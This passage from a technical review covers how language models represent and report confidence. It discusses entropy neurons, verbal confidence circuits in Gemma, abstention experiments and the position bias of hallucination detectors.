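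One reply is that semantic entropy was never meant to catch errors that a model makes consistently. According to *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), a 2024 paper on the method by Farquhar and others treated confidently wrong answers as a separate problem from the arbitrary answers that semantic entropy targets. This is a fair defence, but it doesn't help a user who sees only a low uncertainty score.

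The same study found that nine Qwen and Llama models had assigned the correct answer a probability of at least 20% in 16% to 47% of their hallucinations, depending on the model. This probability was measured at the point where the model committed to an answer. If those probabilities carried over to complete answers, ten samples would include the correct one at least once in about 89% of such cases.

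A more practical reply is to consult a different model. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures the probability that a second model assigns to the wording of the first model's answer. In one example, the first model confidently gave the wrong year, 1942, and the second assigned it a low probability. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that even when a model was highly consistent with itself, other models disagreed more with its wrong answers than with its right ones. Chen, Da and colleagues exempt such comparisons from their criticism, along with detectors trained on answers that people have marked right or wrong.

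A second model can share the first one's misconceptions, just as the members of a classifier ensemble can rely on the same misleading cue. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out another difficulty. A model trained to say "I don't know" does so with low entropy, so a score based on entropy alone can't distinguish an honest refusal from a confident correct answer. A system therefore has to recognize refusals separately.

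Comparing models also does not solve the problem of ambiguous questions. In tests by Tomov and colleagues, disagreement among three models was one of the best signals on TriviaQA but no better than chance on MAQA\*. If one model always names Holloway as the voice of the snake and another always names Johansson, both may be right, even though their disagreement suggests that at least one is wrong. Only the user can say which film they meant.

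## How language models compute and adjust confidence internally

The methods in the previous section use only a language model's outputs. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also inspect the numbers it computes while producing an answer, change some of them, and see how its confidence changes. They have found neurons that flatten or sharpen the output distribution, and a point just after the answer where the model seems to store an assessment of that answer.

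### Neurons that act like a temperature

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called the *hidden state*, and each layer adds to these numbers. After the last layer, *layer normalization* divides the hidden state by a measure of its overall size, and a matrix converts the result into a logit for every possible next token.

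Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied a group of last-layer neurons called *entropy neurons*. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern to the hidden state, in an amount that depends on the text. These patterns lie in directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero, so they barely affect any logit directly. But the neurons' weights in GPT-2 are unusually large, which suggests that they serve a purpose, since training tends to shrink weights that don't.

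The neurons have their effect through the division. Let $h$ be the hidden state, $s$ its size and $W$ the matrix, so that the logits are $z=Wh/s$ (leaving out some constants). An entropy neuron adds an amount $a$ of a pattern $n$ for which $Wn$ is close to zero, and the size grows to $s'$. The new logits are

$$z'=\frac{W(h+a\,n)}{s'}\approx\frac{Wh}{s'}=\frac{s}{s'}\,z$$

All the logits shrink by the same factor, as in temperature scaling with a temperature of $s'/s$. Temperature scaling uses one temperature for every input, but an entropy neuron can produce a different one for each token.

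Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 3 and raises one answer's logit relative to another's. The second has no direct effect on either logit. The model divides both numbers by the length of the hidden state, and the gap between the two logits is five times the first number after this division.

| Second number | Length | First number after division | Logit gap | Confidence in the leading answer |
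|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.0 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.6 | 3 | 95.3% |
| 9.5 | 10 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 82% |

The evidence for the leading answer is 3 in every row. Only the second number changes, which lowers the confidence from 99.3% to 82% without changing the answer.

To check that real neurons work this way, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average value and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the test while holding the divisor used in normalization constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, this did not significantly affect the change in loss. For six entropy neurons, it removed much of the change, and for some of them nearly all of it.

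One of the six neurons hedges the model's predictions. It slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It is especially active when text repeats itself, where it limits the confidence that comes from copying. The researchers showed the model passages of 100 tokens, each twice in a row. During the second copy, the model could predict the next token by copying what had followed the same words in the first, so its entropy fell. When the researchers kept the neuron's activation from rising above its average from the first copy, entropy fell by up to a further 70%.

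The parts of the network that do the copying, called *induction heads*, help activate this neuron. Disabling three of them brought the neuron's activity almost back to its level during the first copy of the text. So the model has a mechanism that reduces confidence when an answer comes from repeated context, but this experiment gives no evidence that the mechanism depends on whether the repeated text is true.

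The same paper describes *token frequency neurons*, which move the output towards or away from the overall token frequencies in the training data, which are a reasonable default when the model is uncertain.

If entropy neurons work by changing the size in the division, dividing by a constant should disable them. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, made this change to GPT-2 models, replacing one normalization step at a time and fine-tuning the model after each replacement. In GPT-2 Medium, switching off the three strongest entropy neurons then no longer affected the loss. The altered model was also more confident. Its average entropy was 12% lower, and its ECE rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, but gives an interval of 0.018 to 0.020.)

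This confirms how the neurons work, but it doesn't show that losing them caused all of the overconfidence. Normalization occurs throughout the network, and Baroni and colleagues suspect that removing it also disturbed other parts. The neurons had less effect even in a control model that kept its normalization and received only the fine-tuning.

### Copying a false statement

Because entropy neurons respond to repeated text, they might also influence whether a model repeats a false claim from its prompt. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues tested this in *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They sorted the completions into those that matched the context ("Italy"), those that matched the model's memory ("France"), and those that matched neither.

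The researchers then fixed the entropy neurons at their average values and counted how many answers changed groups. They did the same with 100 random sets of other neurons from the last layer for comparison. Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, had 12 entropy neurons among the 8,192 in that layer. With those 12 neurons fixed, it completed "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is" with "Japanese" instead of "English". The table gives percentages, with the average for random neurons in brackets.

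| Model | From neither source to context | From memory to context | All answers that changed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5 (0.3) | 0.4 (0.2) | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2 (0.2) | 0.5 (0.9) | 0.5 |
| GPT-2 | 3.3 (0.4) | 0.0 (1.2) | 0.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0 (0.7) | 0.0 (0.3) | 0.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0 (0.3) | 2.2 (0.6) | 0.5 |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. Some of the models' answers matched neither the context nor the model's stored knowledge. In four of the models, switching off entropy neurons moved more of these answers to the context than switching off random neurons did. But this group was small. The published percentages imply that it included only about one in six of Phi-1.5's answers, so the 2.5% shift within the group amounts to about 0.4% of all its answers.

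Support is weaker when memory and context compete directly. In Llama, GPT-2 and Pythia, fewer answers moved from memory to the context than with random neurons. In addition, 0.4% of the answers Llama had copied from the context switched to memory, compared with none for random neurons. Only 0.5% of all Llama's answers changed groups, so most of the changes were probably from context to memory.

The "neither" group is also hard to interpret. Llama completed a false statement about the capital of Harney County with "Burns", the actual county seat. This counted as neither source because the model's answer without the false statement was "Oregon".

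Entropy neurons should have little effect on which answer a model gives, because the models always gave their most probable token, and rescaling the logits does not change which token that is. The changed answers must come from side effects, such as the neurons' small direct influence on the logits. Recording the probabilities of "Italy" and "France" would have tested the neurons' main function, but the published results cover only the chosen answers. The results therefore explain very little about why a model follows misleading context, and they do not show how the neurons affect its confidence when it does.

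### Where stated confidence comes from

When a user asks a model how sure it is, the model could work out a figure at that moment or retrieve an assessment it had already made. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) investigated which happens in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They gave the model a trivia question with its own earlier answer, then asked it to rate its confidence. The ratings were moderately informative, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

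The two tokens that mattered most were the line break directly after the answer and the colon after which the model writes its rating. Each token can draw only on earlier ones, so any assessment stored in the hidden state at the line break must have formed without the later request for a rating.

The first intervention was *steering*. The researchers subtracted the average hidden state for low-confidence answers from the average for high-confidence ones, then added the difference to the hidden state for new questions. Adding the difference at the line break raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Steering worked best in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon. It had no effect at the token after the line break or at the last token before the answer. These results show that a change at the line break can alter the stated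 confidence, but not that the model normally uses information from there.

*Patching* tests whether the line break carries enough information to produce the rating. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with meaningless averages, and confidence dropped to the lowest category. When they then restored the original hidden state at the line break in just one layer, part of the lost confidence returned. In the reverse test, they left the answer intact and replaced the line break's hidden state with an average, which partly disrupted the ratings. So the line break contributes to the rating, but other parts of the network must contribute too.

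To test whether the hidden state there carries information about confidence or only encodes the answer, which the model would judge later, the researchers transplanted the state from one question to another. A state from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence answer. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence had a much smaller effect. The transplanted state therefore carried some information about confidence that still affected the rating when the question and answer were different.

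*Attention blocking* traced the route by preventing one token from drawing on another. With a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9, the results were as follows:

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed | Most affected layers |
|---|---|---|
| From the colon to the question and answer | about 10%, no more than in a control test | none in particular |
| From the colon to the line break | about 21% | 30 to 36 |
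| From the line break to the answer | about 20% | 22 to 28 |

This suggests that information about the answer reaches the line break first and the colon later. If the model worked out its rating only when asked, the first row should have had a large effect. But cutting the link between the colon and the line break left nearly four in five ratings unchanged. With a longer prompt, cutting this link had no effect, perhaps because the information could travel through the hundred or so tokens in between. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues describe this route as the main one, but not the only one, in the settings they studied.

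They also tested whether the rating only reflects how probable the answer's tokens were. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Steering just before the answer had no effect, which also suggests that the rating reflects more than token probabilities, because the hidden state there produces the probabilities for the first answer token. The researchers conclude that the model makes a separate and richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question.

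Despite drawing on richer information, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75). The additional information could include how familiar the topic seems or how confidently people usually write about it.

The line break played a similar role with questions on mathematics and general knowledge, and in Qwen 2.5 7B. It also did so in Magistral Small, which reasons at length before it answers, but replacing the hidden state at the line break had little effect in that model because the reasoning text carried the same information.

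Other models also state confidence levels that differ from their token probabilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the two measures in 30 models and found an average correlation of only 0.135 across individual questions on classification tasks. The correlation is low partly because many models rate their confidence in nearly every answer as 8 or 10 out of 10, so the ratings vary little. Models trained to follow instructions had an average ECE of 0.287 for stated confidence, compared with 0.191 for the base models.

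### Confidence and the decision not to answer

A model can also act on its confidence by declining to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The models first had to choose an answer, then saw the same questions with a fifth option to abstain.

GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round predicted these decisions much better than the question's difficulty or subject did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Abstaining raised its accuracy only slightly, from 63.7% on all the questions to 69.1% on those it still answered.

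To show that confidence causes abstention, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B at the last token before its answer. Without steering, it abstained on 28% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence cut it to 7%. From the first extreme to the second, the model answered nearly three times as many questions, but its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. The questions it declined under low-confidence steering were therefore not much harder for it than the ones it answered.

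This may have steered the decision to abstain more than the model's confidence. The researchers built the steering direction by comparing cases where the best answer was far more probable than the abstention option with cases where the two were close, so adding it would be expected to change abstention. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But they measured the shift in confidence as the change in the gap between the best answer and abstention, and the model abstains when that gap is negative, so the 67% follows partly from how they defined the shift.

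In all four models tested, the confidence a model stated in a separate prompt helped to predict whether it would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for its answer probabilities. But stated confidence predicted whether the answer was right less well than the answer probabilities did. In Gemma, the hidden state just before the answer reflected both kinds of confidence but separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. A signal can therefore strongly influence a model's behavior even if it is a poor predictor of whether the model's answer is right.

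*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), a follow-up from June, finds a sharper separation between stated confidence and correctness in the newer Gemma 4. The internal direction for stated confidence strongly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain, but was almost unrelated to the direction for being right. Steering the model towards low confidence, using only the part specific to stated confidence, made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, possibly because the model already rarely abstained.

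Kumaran, Daw and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain when its confidence was below a given threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. It abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it did not apply the number literally. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. The original wording of the instruction had little effect on Gemma, and the researchers tried 20 paraphrases to find one that worked well.

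### Internal signals in new settings

A detector that reads a model's internal signals could warn users about likely errors without sampling more answers. This would work only if the signals remain informative when the task or prompt changes.

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) found that how well one internal signal predicted correct answers depended on the question format. The signal was how much a model's feed-forward layers, which store much of its factual knowledge, changed its prediction of the next token. Classifiers trained on this score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.77 across six models on open trivia questions, but below 0.56 for all five models tested on multiple-choice questions. Classifiers that used the entropy and ranking of predicted tokens at every layer scored at least 0.71 on both kinds of question. Liu, Jain and colleagues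 trained a new classifier for each dataset, so these results do not show that a detector trained on one task would work on another.

In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined detectors that flag false reports of objects in image captions. They compared these detectors with a rule that considers only how far into the caption the object's name appears. The rule works surprisingly well because false reports tend to come late in the caption. To see which detectors depended on position, the researchers deleted the sentences before an object, or replaced them with uninformative text, and compared how much each detector's score for that object changed. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

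| What the detector uses | AUROC | Share of the score change due to position |
|---|---|---|
| How well the image features alone predict the object | 0.748 | none |
| Similarity between the word and image regions | 0.823 | 20% |
| Similarity to image regions and to the end of the prompt | 0.828 | 67% |
| Attention from the word to the image | 0.814 | 93% |
| Attention from the word to earlier caption words | 0.834 | 98% |
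| Position only, relative to caption length | 0.846 | – |

The position rule, which ignores both the image and the meaning of the caption, beats every detector in the table. The attention-based detectors still worked almost as well when the researchers replaced the photograph with a blank grey image and kept the original caption and labels. A detector that relied on the photograph should have failed this test, as the detector in the first row did.

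The researchers then asked the model to describe the smallest or least obvious objects first. False objects appeared much earlier in the caption, and both attention-based detectors fell to near chance. These two detectors involve no training and only add up attention weights, but their scores depend on position, so they work only when errors appear in their usual place. The signals were not all redundant, however, since combining the position rule with the detectors in the table and two based on output probabilities raised AUROC from 0.83 to 0.89.

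The evidence on stated confidence in Gemma 3 is stronger in one respect, because the researchers intervened on the signal and found a similar pattern with other prompts, datasets and models. But they did not test whether these findings hold when the context is misleading. Their prompts contained a question and an answer, with no retrieved passages.

### Confidence from the context and from the question

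None of these studies separates confidence that comes from the context from confidence that comes from the question itself. The nearest attempt is *LLM Microscope*, which gave models the same trivia questions with no passage, a correct one, an incorrect one or an irrelevant one. Llama 3 8B answered 71% of questions correctly without a passage, 89% with a correct one, 36% with an incorrect one and 58% with an irrelevant one.

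Liu, Jain and colleagues define the benefit of a passage $C$ for a question $Q$ as the change in the log-probability of the correct answer $y$:

$$\log p(y\mid Q,C)-\log p(y\mid Q)$$

If a passage raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80%, the benefit is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. This measures what the passage contributed, but only someone who already knows the correct answer can compute it.

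They therefore also built a substitute from two internal scores. One measures how closely the hidden states for the answer resemble those of the passage tokens that received the most attention. The other is the feed-forward score described above, a rough measure of reliance on memory. They rescaled the second score so that both had the same average, then subtracted it from the first. A high result should mean that the model relied more on the passage than on its memory.

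On average across four models, this result was higher for the correct passage than for the incorrect one on 79% of questions. The models' stated confidence was higher with the correct passage on only about 20%. Identical ratings for both passages counted as failures, and models often repeat the same few numbers, so the lower figure does not mean that stated confidence was worse than guessing.

One of the two internal scores is a similarity and the other is a distance between probability distributions, so their sum or difference has no fixed relation to the probability of the answer. In ContrastiveCAMs for image classifiers, by contrast, the contributions of the regions add up exactly to the differences between logits. The scores are also ambiguous. A model may draw more on a correct passage because the passage agrees with what it learned in training. In that case, the method would favour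 an old article over a new one whenever a fact has changed.

Researchers could use the attention-blocking method of Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues to test whether irrelevant text raises a model's confidence. They could add passages like those in *NOVA* to the prompt, then block attention from the line break to the passage in one run and to the question in another. If blocking attention to an irrelevant passage about sourdough bread lowered the model's stated confidence, that part of the confidence had no basis.

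Blocking the passage only at the line break would not be enough, because the answer's tokens have already absorbed the passage's information. Researchers would have to block the passage at every later token, or compare the hidden state with one from a run without the passage. Even then, the division would not always be unique. If a model has 95% confidence from the question alone, and still has 95% after a passage repeating the same fact is added, the comparison would show that the passage contributed nothing, even if the model had taken its answer from it.
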